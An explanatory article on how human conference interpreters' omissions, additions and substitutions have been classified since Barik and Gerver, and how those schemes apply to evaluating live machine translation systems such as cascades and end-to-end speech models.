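# Evaluating errors in real-time AI translation: what research on conference interpreting shows

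## How interpreters and machines translate live speech

Simultaneous interpreting is the spoken translation of a speech while the speaker is still talking. It dates from the early 1920s, when wired sound equipment first made it practical, as Lu and Fantinuoli (2025) recount in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*. In machine interpreting, software takes in live speech and returns speech or captions in another language. Computer scientists more often call this "simultaneous speech translation". In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) distinguishes machine interpreting from dubbing and other speech translation because it serves people during a live event, and nobody can edit the output before it reaches them.

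During 2025 and 2026, real-time AI translation spread to ordinary phones and video meetings. Anyone who relies on it needs to know how to classify and measure its mistakes, and whether a person following the event can catch them as they happen. Research on human interpreters is relevant to both questions. Since about 1970, researchers have recorded professional interpreters at work, compared their versions with the original speeches and classified the differences.

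### The booth

Conference interpreters usually work in a booth, a small soundproof enclosure next to the meeting room. They hear the speaker through headphones and talk into a microphone that feeds the audience's headsets. According to the ATC, a British association of translation companies, the international standard for permanent booths, ISO 17651, covers sound insulation and visual contact between the interpreters and the people in the room.

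AIIC, the professional body for conference interpreters, has a rule that nobody should normally work alone in a booth. In the simplest case, a meeting in two languages, two interpreters share one booth and both work in both directions. Larger meetings typically have a booth for each language. Chmiel (2008), in *Boothmates Forever?*, surveyed 200 freelance AIIC members with about 25 years of experience on average, who reported turns of 15 to 45 minutes, with a mean of 29. Interpreters take half-hour turns to limit fatigue, and researchers have tested how longer turns affect accuracy.

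The interpreter whose microphone is off is only partly resting. Of Chmiel's respondents, 92% use the time for last-minute preparation when documents arrive late, and 90% go through material for the next speech. Two thirds try to follow the speech in case their partner needs help, which usually means finding a document the speaker has mentioned, writing down a number or supplying a missing term. But 45% sometimes leave the booth to smoke or make a phone call.

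Correcting errors is a small part of a booth partner's job. Even when a partner asks for it, 47% of the interpreters surveyed point out mistakes rarely, very rarely or never. They hold back partly out of tact and partly because speech moves too fast. One interpreter on the Paris market explained that "by the time you write down something 3 sentences have gone by". Only one in five recipients answered the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough. Still, interpreters have long had a colleague in the booth who could check their work live, and the profession has mostly used that colleague for other things. Remote work weakens this partnership further. *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance* (Chmiel et al., 2025) cites EU interpreters who found it stressful to manage chat channels, microphone settings and handovers on screen.

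An interpreter speaks a little behind the speaker, a gap researchers call the ear-voice span. It averages two to five seconds in the work reviewed in *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple, 2025). An interpreter who follows too closely has too little context, makes errors and produces stilted sentences that copy the original word order. One who falls too far behind forgets things and has to rush to catch up, which also lowers quality. A rule of thumb from interpreter training is to start a sentence only when confident of finishing it without an awkward stop. Experienced interpreters open with simple structures that they can complete in several ways, so they can start before they know how the speaker's sentence will end.

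### Why live speech is harder than a text

A translator of written text can read to the end of a sentence, look up a term and return to the page the next morning. Live speech allows none of this, because the speaker sets the pace and a translated sentence can't be taken back once listeners have heard it.

Live speech is also messier than written text. Speakers break off, start again, leave out words that listeners can infer, and make mistakes. Lu and Fantinuoli add that tone, pace, pauses and gesture carry part of the meaning but barely appear in a transcript. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says "million" when the context makes clear that they mean "billion". A good interpreter may quietly say "billion", whereas a literal translation repeats the mistake, and the audience may well blame the translation.

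Listeners usually wear the headset because they do not understand the speaker, so they cannot check the translation against the original. They would not notice a missing sentence or a wrong figure. Human interpreters can say that they did not catch a number. Fantinuoli argues that current machine systems typically default to the most probable output when the input is unclear, and give the listener no sign of doubt.

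### One sentence through a cascade

Traditional machine interpreters use a cascade of separate programs that recognise speech, translate the text and produce a voice, each working on the previous program's output. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (Iranzo-Sánchez, Mas-Mollà and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent cascade. IWSLT is a yearly research conference where teams enter systems in a shared test.

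**Speech recognition** turns sound into words. The audio arrives in chunks, about one second long in the team's standard setting. Each new chunk joins a buffer of recent sound, and the recogniser transcribes the whole buffer again, so its transcript keeps changing. In the illustration, the first draft reads "the ether near Plasencia". A moment later, with more sound, it reads "the weather in Palencia reminds me of Valencia and". The system therefore needs a rule for when a word is final. The strictest common rule accepts only the opening words on which successive drafts agree, which here is only "the". Looser rules tolerate small differences between drafts and release words sooner. For recognition, the team chose a looser rule that compares words letter by letter and accepts near-matches.

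**Segmentation** divides a stream of words into units to translate. Speech has no full stops, so some systems cut the audio at fixed lengths or at pauses. Others, as *SASST* (2025) describes, learn to cut where a unit of meaning is complete. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues rely on punctuation. When a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark appears, a small alignment program matches the finished translation to its source words and stores the pair as context for later sentences, up to a limit of 20. A cut in the wrong place also causes errors. For example, a full stop after "reminds me" would push "of Valencia" into the next unit.

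The translation step receives the accepted words and the stored context, and produces text in the other language. The team used Qwen 3.5, a large language model that anyone can download. It translates the unfinished sentence again each time new words arrive. For this step, the team kept the strict rule that only the opening words on which successive translations agree become final. A German version could begin "Das Wetter in Palencia" before the speaker reaches the word "Valencia". An early version of the system ran about three and a half seconds behind the speaker from English to German, including computing time.

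A caption system stops at this point. To produce speech, a cascade adds a **synthetic voice** that reads the translated text aloud. The voice can speak only when text arrives, so its pauses fall wherever the earlier programs held words back. *NaturalFlow* (2026) proposes a way to reduce these pauses and notes that much of the research has treated them as a by-product.

Each program receives only the previous program's output, so errors carry over from one to the next. If the recogniser had output "Plasencia", a different Spanish town, the translation would have been a well-formed German sentence about the wrong place. The transcript also leaves out the speaker's tone, so the translation program cannot distinguish a firm statement from a doubtful one when the words are the same.

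### One model from speech to speech

End-to-end systems use a single model to translate source speech directly into text or speech. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one called Hikari. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, Hikari outputs either a piece of a translated word or a special "wait" symbol. It has no separate rule for timing. When the audio so far leaves the next word uncertain, "wait" becomes the more probable output.

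Hikari learned this timing from its training data. The team would have preferred recordings of real interpreters, but these are rare and mostly come from official meetings. Instead, they took 62,300 hours of recorded speech, translated the transcripts with a language model, and matched each translated word to the source word it translates. They placed each translated word just after its match ended, so that it never came before the speaker had said its equivalent. Hikari's translations were competitive with those of systems up to 38 times its size in the 2026 IWSLT test, and it had the shortest delay of all the systems compared when translating from English into German and Russian.

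Cascades are still the usual choice in research. Koshkin and colleagues note that the 2026 test drew only one end-to-end entry. In *Hearing to Translate* (2025), Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tested 22 systems on 16 sets of recordings and found cascades the most reliable overall, though the newest language models with built-in speech input matched or beat them in various settings. The tests used complete recordings, so they don't measure translation under time pressure. Cascades also make errors easier to study because they produce a transcript, which shows whether a mistake arose in recognition or in translation. A model that translates speech directly into speech may not produce one.

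### Waiting for context

Both designs must cope with differences in word order, a problem long familiar to interpreters. Koshkin and colleagues illustrate it with an English sentence that begins "I met the man" and goes on to describe his red hat and blue suitcase. In Japanese, the verb "met" belongs at the end and the description comes before the word for "man", so a translator must remember the beginning of the English sentence while waiting for the rest. Hikari's output stopped for nearly two seconds during a clause of this kind, then resumed in a burst once the word "hat" had arrived.

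German is awkward to translate into English in real time because the verb comes last in a German subordinate clause, as in "that the minister the contract yesterday in Brussels signed has". English puts "signed" near the front. A system that always stays, say, three words behind the speaker has to output a verb before hearing it, and may say "signed" when the speaker goes on to say "rejected". A longer fixed wait avoids such guesses but delays every sentence, including the easy ones. This is the argument for adaptive timing, in which the wait depends on the sentence.

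In the 2025 IWSLT test, the system built by Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues was much faster than the winner but translated less well, and human judges clearly preferred the slower system. For one category of the 2026 test, the team wanted an average delay below two seconds, which none of their ordinary settings reached. They got there by displaying provisional words that the system could overwrite a moment later. This works for captions, though the text flickers somewhat. A synthetic voice cannot take back a word it has already spoken, so spoken output has to sacrifice something else to gain speed. Delay is also a problem in itself, and some evaluation schemes count it as an error.

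### Systems in use in late 2026

The most widely available kind of machine interpreter is a phone app. Google Translate, for example, plays a running translation through headphones. Kapur (2026) reported in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* that over a third of its live sessions last longer than five minutes. On 2 December 2026, Google began to move the app to a new model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, which covers more than 70 languages and also runs on smart glasses. Google says the translation starts in under two seconds, down from over three, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*.

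Video meetings are another large use. Google Meet offers the new model to individual subscribers, with business customers to follow. According to McHugh-Johnson (2025), in *How AI made Meet's language translation possible*, earlier audio translation technology worked in three steps and often took 10 to 20 seconds. A single audio model shortened the delay. At the time, the head of product for audio quality in Meet called two to three seconds "sort of a sweet spot", because people found faster translation hard to understand. The new figure of under two seconds measures only how long the translation takes to start, so it does not show whether Google still considers two to three seconds the best lag during a speech.

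The German company DeepL sells a translation service for business conversations, such as customer support calls and negotiations. On 26 November 2026 it released Aure v2, a model that translates directly from speech to speech in six languages (Faisal, 2026, *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet*). Smaller firms sell add-ons for meetings and events. Palabra.ai, for example, offers translation of Zoom, Meet and Teams calls (*Real-Time AI Translator for Live Voice & Audio*).

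Google and OpenAI also sell access to live translation models, which developers can build into their own products. In June 2026, Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* reported that the ride-hailing company Grab was testing the model for calls between drivers and travellers at pickup points. Caption systems cover languages and settings that don't need a synthetic voice. *Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation Web Application for Estonian* (Podziubanchuk, Olev and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source cascade that turns live Estonian speech into English, Russian or Ukrainian text.

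The makers of these products mostly publish information about speed. DeepL says that Aure v2 halved the median delay of its predecessor and translated better than six competing systems in internal tests. EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) pointed out that the company did not name the six systems, explain its testing method, give the delay in seconds or say what it counted as an error. Without that definition, nobody outside DeepL can tell whether a dropped sentence counted as an error, or whether it counted for more than a clumsy phrase.

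## Omissions, additions and substitutions

Researchers who studied human interpreters in the 1960s also had to decide what to count as an error. In his 1969 doctoral thesis at the University of North Carolina, Henri Barik developed a classification that many still use, and *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation* (Barik, 1971) brought it to a wider audience.

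An interpreter can depart from a speech by leaving something out, adding something, or replacing what the speaker said with something else. Barik (1994), a later reprint of the article, reserves the word "error" for a substitution "at considerable variance with the original version". Anything milder is a departure, meaning a difference that anyone could identify by comparing the two versions, whether or not it misled a listener.

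In *A Look at Simultaneous Interpretation*, Barik (1974) collected departures from the original by playing taped passages to two professional, two student and two amateur French-English interpreters. In each pair, one person's stronger language was English and the other's was French. The passages were spontaneous speech, semi-prepared speech, and prepared texts in an "oral" and a "written" style. Because the speech was on tape, everyone who interpreted a passage heard the same words at the same pace, but the interpreters had no speaker to watch and no audience to address. There was only one person for each combination of skill and stronger language, so Barik's comparisons can suggest patterns but not establish them.

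### The four omissions

The examples that follow come from an imaginary school inspector's speech, with the interpreter's version also in English.

In a *skipping* omission, the least serious kind, the interpreter drops a word or short phrase, but the sentence stays grammatical and the listener loses little. For example, the inspector says, "The new school opened on a cold Monday in January", and the interpreter leaves out "cold".

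In a *comprehension* omission, the interpreter leaves out a larger piece because they have not understood it or cannot put it into words. Suppose the inspector says that the budget rose, that the Treasury clawed back the capital grants, and that every class now has a teacher. The listener hears about the budget and the teachers but not the grants. *The Impact of Non-Native English on Omissions in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Kıncal, 2020) quotes Barik's phrase for the result, "a definite loss in meaning".

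A *delay* omission happens when the interpreter falls behind. The inspector lists six towns and adds, "The results were good", while the interpreter is still on the fourth town. When the inspector starts a new topic, the interpreter skips the sentence about the results to catch up, even though it was easy. Kıncal explains such losses with a model by the interpreting researcher Daniel Gile, in which listening, memory and speaking draw on the same limited attention. Interpreters work so close to the limit that a difficulty in one sentence can cause a loss in a later one. Bozok and Kıncal (2022), in *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting*, found this pattern among Turkish students, who often lost the sentence after a long list. One student working into English dropped five sentences in a row.

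In a *compounding* omission, the interpreter drops some material and joins the rest into a new sentence. The inspector says, "The school has a new gym, which the council paid for, and a new library, which the parents paid for." The interpreter says, "The school has a new gym and library, which the council paid for." Most of the message survives, but listeners are wrongly told that the council paid for the library.

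### The four additions

A *qualifier* addition inserts a word such as "very", so that "The pupils were tired" becomes "The pupils were very tired". An *elaboration* explains or expands, as when "They sat the SATs in May" becomes "They sat the SATs, the national tests, in May". A *relationship* addition supplies a connecting word that the speaker did not use. The inspector says, "Attendance fell. The bus route closed." The interpreter says, "Attendance fell because the bus route closed." The one extra word adds a causal claim that the inspector never made.

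*Closure* additions complete a sentence that the interpreter has cut or rephrased. The inspector says, "The governors, who had asked twice for a survey, wanted a new roof before the winter." The interpreter has lost the second half and adds a neutral ending, saying, "The governors asked twice for a survey, and that was their position."

### The five substitutions

Barik graded substitutions by how much they change the meaning, and distinguished wrong words from changed phrasing. The table applies the definitions in Bozok and Kıncal to one invented sentence: "The council closed the old bridge in March because engineers found cracks in two of its pillars."

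| Type | What changes | Interpreter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Mild semantic error | One word is wrong, but the sentence means much the same | The council closed the old bridge in March because technicians found cracks in two of its pillars. |
| Gross semantic error | One word is wrong and the meaning changes substantially | The council sold the old bridge in March because engineers found cracks in two of its pillars. |
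| Mild phrasing change | The structure changes and the gist stays | In March engineers found two cracked pillars, so the council closed the old bridge. |
| Substantial phrasing change | The wording differs a good deal, and only part of the gist comes across | The council closed the old bridge in the spring because it was unsafe. |
| Gross phrasing change | The message does not come across | The council will close the old bridge if engineers find cracks. |

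The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The fourth version replaces the cracked pillars with "unsafe", which one analyst could call a substitution and another an omission. The definition of a gross phrasing change also includes omissions that alter the meaning. Two people who apply the same list may therefore count errors differently unless they first agree how to treat such cases.

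### What Barik and his successors counted

Lambert (1984) reports in *Recall and Recognition Among Conference Interpreters* that the less skilled of the six interpreters in Barik's study omitted more, made more translation errors and translated more literally. None of the six added much, though the better interpreters added slightly more. Professionals did equally well in both directions, while the others did better from their stronger language into their weaker one. This is surprising because interpreters seldom have to work into anything but their mother tongue. Perhaps inexperienced interpreters' performance suffers more from misunderstanding a speech than from struggling to phrase it.

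The interpreters typically spoke two to three seconds behind the tape and used the speaker's pauses to deliver their versions. They omitted more when the gap was long and risked mistranslating when it was very short. Falling behind is less of a problem for a machine, because software can store a long stretch of speech without forgetting it.

Bozok and Kıncal used Barik's categories for a more detailed count. They adapted two TEDx talks about Syrian refugee children, one in Turkish and one in English, and had the same bilingual speaker deliver both. Four professionals and ten final-year students interpreted them. The professionals made 519 omissions across the two talks, about 65 per person per talk. Roughly two thirds were skipping omissions, and only four were comprehension omissions.

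The professionals made slightly fewer omissions than the students, but the two groups differed much more in the types of omission they made. Professionals averaged 79 omissions into English and 51 into Turkish, compared with 83 and 60 for students. Into English, each student made about 39 delay omissions, compared with 21 for each professional. The professionals skipped more small items, about 52 each, compared with at most 38 for the students.

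The students also omitted more when working into English, their weaker language, whereas Barik's less skilled interpreters omitted more when working into their stronger language. Both samples were small and the language pairs differed, so neither study establishes which direction is harder.

The same four professionals made 411 substitutions, 118 of them in the two gross categories, or about 15 serious changes of meaning per person per talk. This figure is only a rough guide, because it rests on four people and on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as gross. Still, a comparison that assumes a professional's version has no errors would be biased against the machine.

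Barik's categories can also point to the cause of a problem. In Kıncal's experiment, eight students interpreted a speech on climate change from English into Turkish. A North American read the first half, and a West African with a strong accent read the second half slightly more slowly. Omissions of Barik's four types rose from 51 to 105. The increase came from comprehension omissions, which rose from 10 to 71, while delay omissions stayed almost level, at 24 and 22. The accented half always came second, so tiredness may have played some part. But tired interpreters would probably also have fallen behind more often. Since delay omissions did not rise, the students seem to have omitted more words mainly because they could not make them out.

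### Gerver's experiments on speed and noise

Around 1970, the psycholinguist David Gerver made the task harder for interpreters and measured how their output changed.

For his speed experiment, he recruited ten professional conference interpreters. Five interpreted a recorded passage and five shadowed it, repeating the words aloud in the same language. Shadowers listen and speak at once but do not translate, so the comparison shows what translating adds to the load. The speaker's pace rose about every 110 words, from 95 words a minute to 112, 120, 142 and then 164.

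According to Pio's *The Relation Between ST Delivery Rate and Quality in Simultaneous Interpretation*, Gerver counted omissions of single words, of phrases, and of stretches of eight words or more. He also counted substitutions of words and phrases, and corrections, where the interpreter went back and repaired a word or phrase. Gerver classified departures from the source by length, whereas Barik graded substitutions by how much they damaged the meaning. Barik's list has no category for corrections.

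As the pace rose, every kind of departure from the original became more frequent. Shadowers kept up by talking faster, and their distance behind the speaker grew only slightly. The interpreters spoke at a fairly steady rate and fell further behind, until their ear-voice span had almost doubled. Gerver argued that interpreters divide their attention between listening to the incoming speech, translating the previous passage and checking their own words. When these tasks together exceed their capacity, they miss material and leave mistakes uncorrected. The five steps of 110 words took less than five minutes in total, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the result.

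Interpreters' own preferences fit these findings. Most consider 100 to 120 English words a minute best for speech without a script, according to *Coping Strategies for Fast Delivery in Simultaneous Interpretation*. The paper also cites a suggested maximum of 100 for texts read aloud, which lack the hesitations and repetitions that give an interpreter time to catch up. Tests of machines against human interpreters should therefore report how fast the speakers talked, because at 160 words a minute interpreters will depart from the original in ways they would have avoided at 110.

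Gerver (1971), *Simultaneous and Consecutive Interpretation and Human Information Processing*, tested the effect of noise rather than speed. Interpreters shadowed and interpreted speech in quiet, moderately noisy and extremely noisy conditions. Lambert reports that they omitted more in both tasks as the noise increased. They also made significantly more errors when interpreting than when shadowing, in both moderate and extreme noise. Their speech slowed and their silent pauses lengthened more when interpreting than when shadowing.

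Noise did not change the lag behthe speaker, which stayed at about 5.7 words for interpreting and two for shadowing. At 120 words a minute, 5.7 words take just under three seconds, which agrees with Barik's measurement. The lag may have stayed the same because noise stops interpreters from hearing some words, and waiting longer does not recover them, whereas fast speech leaves them with a backlog to clear.

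### Classifying one sentence

An invented example shows how the classification works and where Barik and Gerver would differ. A health official says, "Last year maternal mortality fell by about 70 per cent in the rural districts, thanks to the midwives, the clinics and the new ambulances." An interpreter says, "Last year maternal mortality fell by about 70 per cent, thanks to better local care." A machine interpreter translates the whole sentence but changes "fell by" to "fell to".

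An analyst first divides the original into pieces of information that could each be right or wrong. Here, the pieces are the year, the thing measured, the size of the change, the place and the three causes. The analyst then looks for each piece in the translation and names whatever does not match.

The interpreter kept the year, the measure and the size of the fall. Leaving out "in the rural districts" is an omission, and replacing the midwives, clinics and ambulances with "better local care" is a substitution.

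The omission is hard to classify. It looks like skipping, because the phrase is short and the sentence is still grammatical. But Barik also required that the listener lose very little through skipping, and this listener may now believe that mortality fell by 70 per cent across the whole country. If the official was speaking quickly and the interpreter had fallen behind, it may have been a delay omission. Unlike a transcript, a recording that preserves the timing of both voices would help to decide between the two.

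The change to the causes is easier to classify as a substantial phrasing change, because the interpreter still credits local health services but drops the details. An analyst could instead record three omissions and the addition of "better local care", which would bring the interpreter's total to five departures. The simplest way to avoid this is a rule that anything replacing the original words counts as one substitution.

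The machine made one departure, replacing "by" with "to". This is a gross semantic error because it changes the whole claim. If the rate was previously 200 deaths per 100,000 births, the official means that it is now about 60, but the machine's listeners would think it is about 140.

Under Gerver's categories, the interpreter omitted one phrase and substituted another, while the machine substituted one word, so the machine's departures from the original are both fewer and shorter. A count of matching words favours the machine even more strongly, since it kept 23 of the 24 original words and the interpreter kept only 12. None of these counts measures the harm to the listener. Whether a score reflects that harm depends on how the scoring scheme weights each departure.

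### The dispute over Barik's method

Interpreters and interpreting researchers objected to Barik's approach for decades. Gile (1999), in *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation*, lists criticism by Bros-Brann in 1975, Stenzl in 1983, Lamberger-Felber in 1998 and himself. In Gile's view, the linguists and psychologists who studied interpreting had norms for errors and omissions that differed from what interpreters themselves consider faithful.

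Part of the disagreement is about what a translation is for. Gile argues that if an interpreter's job is to serve the speaker's aim, a missing detail may be a fault or an improvement, depending on why it is missing. An analyst who only compares the speech with its translation cannot tell which. Interpreters also object to judging speech as though it were a document. Stenzl stressed that interpreters speak to people who process what they hear on the spot. A researcher who can replay the tape or reread a transcript will notice differences that hardly matter to the audience.

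Barik answered Bros-Brann in 1976 with a three-page reply in the translation journal *Babel*. His publisher, John Benjamins, includes the reply in *Henri Barik*, its list of his articles. Stenzl, Gile and Lamberger-Felber later took up the argument again.

Barik has a partial defence, because he did more than match words. He did not count dropped false starts or irrelevant repetitions as omissions, allowed interpreters to leave out articles and fillers such as "well" or "you see", and distinguished mild changes from gross ones. But as Korpal (2012) points out, he regarded all other omissions as mistakes. Interpreters also leave things out on purpose, so this rule treats a sensible cut as the same fault as a lapse of attention. Pio similarly criticises Gerver for treating every deleted word or phrase as a serious omission, even when the cut might have made the speech clearer.

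Barik's names for omissions are also a problem because, as Kıncal observes, they rest on several criteria at once, including the interpreter's likely reason and the effect on the listener. "Comprehension" and "delay" are reasons, which a recording does not always reveal, so Kıncal interviewed the students afterwards. Evaluators cannot interview a machine, but the transcript from a cascade system offers some of the same help.

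Later researchers have mostly kept Barik's three basic kinds of departure but changed what counts against the interpreter. Bozok and Kıncal chose his scheme in 2022 because they considered it the most comprehensive available. Pio used omissions, substitutions and additions to analyse interpretations of two speeches by the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, but counted only omissions that removed important information or rhetoric. She added a category for errors of logic and time, such as a wrong tense or date, and measured long pauses, hesitations and false starts separately. The critics are most persuasive about omissions and mild changes of phrasing, where a good interpreter may have reasons that an outsider cannot see. But saying "fell to" instead of "fell by" is an error by the interpreters' standard as well as by Barik's.

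## When leaving something out is not an error

Interpreters sometimes leave out a phrase because they have run out of attention, and sometimes because they think the audience is better off without it. The difference affects any comparison with machines, because interpreters mostly leave things out, whereas machines mostly distort them. The comparison will favour the machine if the scoring scheme heavily penalises every missing phrase, and the interpreter if it ignores them all.

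### Gile's Effort Models

Daniel Gile, a conference interpreter and researcher, developed the Effort Models in the early 1980s to explain why interpreters with excellent language skills, who knew the subject and could hear the speaker well, still lost pieces of easy speech. He proposed that simultaneous interpreting consists of three tasks, or "Efforts", that compete for limited attention. *Listening* covers hearing and understanding the speaker. *Memory* holds each piece of speech from the moment the interpreter hears it until they have translated or forgotten it. *Production* covers planning and speaking the translation. A further component, *coordination*, divides attention among the other three.

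Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, expresses this as a sum:

total load = listening + memory + production + coordination

The plus signs don't mean exact addition, because the Efforts may share some mental resources. But Gile assumes that each Effort takes some attention, and that all three together take at least as much as any two. Cox (2019), in *Accuracy: Omissions in consecutive versus simultaneous interpreting*, explains that the total load must fit within the interpreter's available attention, and that each Effort must get enough for what it has to do at that moment. An interpreter can therefore fail even with enough attention overall, for instance by giving too much to polishing one sentence and too little to hearing the next.

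Proper names are difficult for interpreters in two ways. "Cliff" is so short that an interpreter who misses one sound can't work out the name from the rest. "Pacific Islands Development Commission" takes a lot of attention to hear, remember and translate. The interpreter may get the long name right but miss the easy phrase after it, much as Turkish students missed the sentence that followed a long list. So the location of an omission does not reliably show its cause.

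Interpreters can shift some of the load by changing how far they lag behind the speaker. Barik's interpreters omitted more when they fell far behind. But according to Napier's *Introduction to the Second Edition*, Dennis Cokely found that sign language interpreters with a shorter lag omitted more and made over twice as many mistakes overall.

Gile's tightrope hypothesis is that interpreters work close to the limit of their attention most of the time, so a small extra demand or a brief lapse is enough to cause an error. If they normally had attention to spare, they would make errors only on difficult passages.

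### The same speech twice

To test this, Gile used a recording of George Fisher, Kodak's newly appointed chief executive, answering a journalist's question. The answer is 245 words long and lasts 100 seconds, or 147 words a minute, which is faster than most interpreters like. It requires no special knowledge, and Gile translated its one technical term, "silver halide", for the participants beforehand.

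Ten professionals interpreted the answer from English into French. All belonged to AIIC, and nine had at least 15 years' experience. Gile recruited them during real conferences, in the first half of the working day and after they had warmed up. He then asked them to interpret the same recording again.

To avoid counting differences that don't matter in practice, Gile included only flagrant errors and omissions. He asked at least two other interpreters to confirm them, and none disagreed.

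The first round produced faults in 17 segments of the speech. In eight of those segments, only one or two of the ten interpreters had trouble, which suggests that the wording was not hard. The second round is stronger evidence of this. Of the first-round faults, 52 can be traced into the second version using Gile's table. The interpreters corrected 30 of them and repeated 22. They also made 11 new faults in places they had interpreted correctly a few minutes earlier. One interpreter rendered "scientists and engineers" correctly, then changed it to "scientists and technicians". Another turned "perhaps" into "certainly". Six of the nine people with a usable second recording made at least one new fault.

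These interpreters could understand and translate the passages, because they had just done so. Varying attention is the most natural explanation, though Gile did not measure attention directly and described the methods used so far as indirect and rather gross. The result also means that one recording of one interpreter reflects luck as well as skill, so a comparison with a machine needs several interpreters, or several attempts by each.

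In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter takes notes and speaks after the speaker pauses. Cox found that nine trainees were 15% more likely to leave something out in consecutive than in simultaneous interpreting, not counting strategic omissions. Gile's models put the higher load on simultaneous work, but Cox suggests that the need to remember speech for longer mattered more than the overall load.

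### Omissions on purpose

The tightrope hypothesis explains omissions that interpreters did not want to make. Korpal (2012), in *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act*, asked whether interpreters also cut material because the listener does not need it.

Korpal took two English speeches from the internet, added digressions, repetitions and asides, and marked 19 passages in each that a sensible interpreter might drop. In one, the speaker says "I was thirty-five" and soon afterwards "I was thirty-five then". Eleven trainees and six professionals interpreted both speeches into Polish, one at 130 words a minute and the other at nearly 180. He varied which speech was fast and which came first.

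At the slower speed, trainees dropped an average of about 8 of the 19 passages and professionals 7. At the higher speed, the averages rose to about 10 and 9. The increase was statistically significant for the trainees but not for the professionals, of whom there were only six. Korpal found no significant difference between the groups, although he had expected trainees to stay close to the original when they had time and professionals to cut more freely.

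Both trainees and professionals agreed that interpreters may omit things deliberately. Korpal then asked them to rate why they had made their own omissions, from 1 (the task took all their mental energy) to 7 (purely to help communication). Trainees averaged 4.05 and professionals 4.31, close to the middle. Some explained that they had to drop redundant parts of the fast speech to avoid losing important ones. Such omissions are deliberate, but the interpreters would not have made them at a slower pace.

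Wang (2024), in *Seeing Omissions from inside the Interpreter's Mind*, also found that only some omissions were errors, while others served communication, were coping techniques or were forced choices. In Tayebi's (2025) survey, *An Unavoidable Error or an Intentional Strategy*, 76% of 42 interpreters called omission intentional condensation rather than a mistake. But the questionnaire screened out people who said they never omitted anything or were not aware of doing so, which probably raised that figure.

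Korpal's list also raises a problem for Gile's test. Korpal considered "Let's concentrate on that for a moment" and "The book is really exciting!" dispensable, but Gile counted leaving out the nearly identical "let's concentrate on that" and "they're really exciting" as faults. These two phrases account for four of the 11 new faults in his second round. The interpreters might have dropped them because, on a second hearing, they knew the phrases added little. Without those four, five of the nine interpreters still made a new fault, so Gile's finding still holds.

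### Pym on risk

In *On omission in simultaneous interpreting* (2008), the translation scholar Anthony Pym distinguishes low-risk omissions from high-risk ones. Interpreters can leave out a repeated phrase, for example, without endangering the purpose of the speech, and this saves time for the parts that matter. Pym reanalysed data from one of Gile's experiments and found that when interpreters worked on the same speech a second time, they tended to repair high-risk omissions, while low-risk ones came up in different places. Interpreters with limited attention can therefore still use judgement, focusing on the parts where a mistake would do most harm.

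The Kodak results partly fit this account. Fisher spoke of "the imaging side of Kodak", meaning its photography business. Three interpreters turned this into "Kodak's image", as if he meant the company's reputation, and all three corrected it in the second round. One of them also turned "capture" into "captive market", and corrected that too. But the two interpreters who left out "enough" from "I know scientists and engineers well enough" never restored it.

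Fisher argued that film was the cheapest and "highest resolution" way to capture images. Seven interpreters left out "highest resolution", and four of the six whose second attempt Gile could check left it out again, even though it was one of Fisher's two reasons for preferring film. Perhaps the phrase was hard to fit in, or perhaps the interpreters thought it less important than a photographer would have.

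Gile criticised Pym's approach in 2021, and Pym replied in *Risk management in translation* (2025). Pym accepted Gile's point that no phrase is high-risk in itself, because the risk depends on who is listening and why. He now speaks of "low-stakes" and "high-stakes" parts of a text. The detail that Fisher had lain awake for "the last two nights" hardly matters in a press conference, but it could matter a great deal in a court case about what someone did on those nights.

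Researchers still disagree about what an error is. Gile asks how anyone can tell whether an interpreter has handled a passage adequately. Pym answers that adequacy depends on whether the translation helps the people involved cooperate. Pym also objects that counting errors and omissions assumes a text has a single, certain meaning to measure against.

Pym's objection is somewhat convincing for asides and shades of emphasis, where a scorer's list of "lost information" may reflect the scorer's own reading. It is much less convincing for numbers, names and negatives. For example, "fell to" in place of "fell by" is wrong on any reading. Pym also notes that a mistake in an unimportant passage can damage trust in the interpreter. Even low-stakes omissions can therefore do harm, particularly when listeners know enough of the original language to notice them.

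### What interpreters say about their own omissions

In Napier (2004), *Interpreting omissions*, ten interpreters translated a university lecture from English into Australian Sign Language. Jemina Napier then showed them the recordings and asked why they had left things out. She sorted their answers into five types, illustrated here with an imaginary lecture on rivers.

A *conscious strategic* omission improves the translation, as when a lecturer repeats a definition from two minutes earlier and the interpreter skips it because the students already have it. In a *conscious intentional* omission, the interpreter also chooses to leave something out but loses information, for example by skipping the word "thalweg" (the line along the deepest part of a riverbed) because they do not know it. A *conscious unintentional* omission happens when the interpreter holds a phrase back to wait for more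 context and then misses the chance to use it. A *conscious receptive* omission comes from bad sound, as when a cough covers a word and the interpreter knows something is missing. In an *unconscious* omission, the interpreter does not remember hearing the words.

The first two types show that a deliberate omission is not necessarily a good one. The student who never hears about the thalweg misses the same information whether the interpreter left it out deliberately or by mistake.

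Cox points out that Napier's types are hard to apply because it is difficult to know what an interpreter was aware of and intended. Napier later ran into this problem herself. For *Interpreting and knowledge mediation in the healthcare setting* (2012), Major and Napier asked ten interpreters to work in the same role-played consultation between a real doctor and a deaf patient with a broken ankle. Of the 412 renditions in the extracts they studied, 81 conveyed less than the doctor had said. They judged 20 of these reductions strategic, and found that 12 lost or changed the core message. Most of the rest lost minor content or softening words, such as the "probably" in the doctor's advice about tablets. Major and Napier had not interviewed the interpreters, and acknowledged that interviews might have changed the figures.

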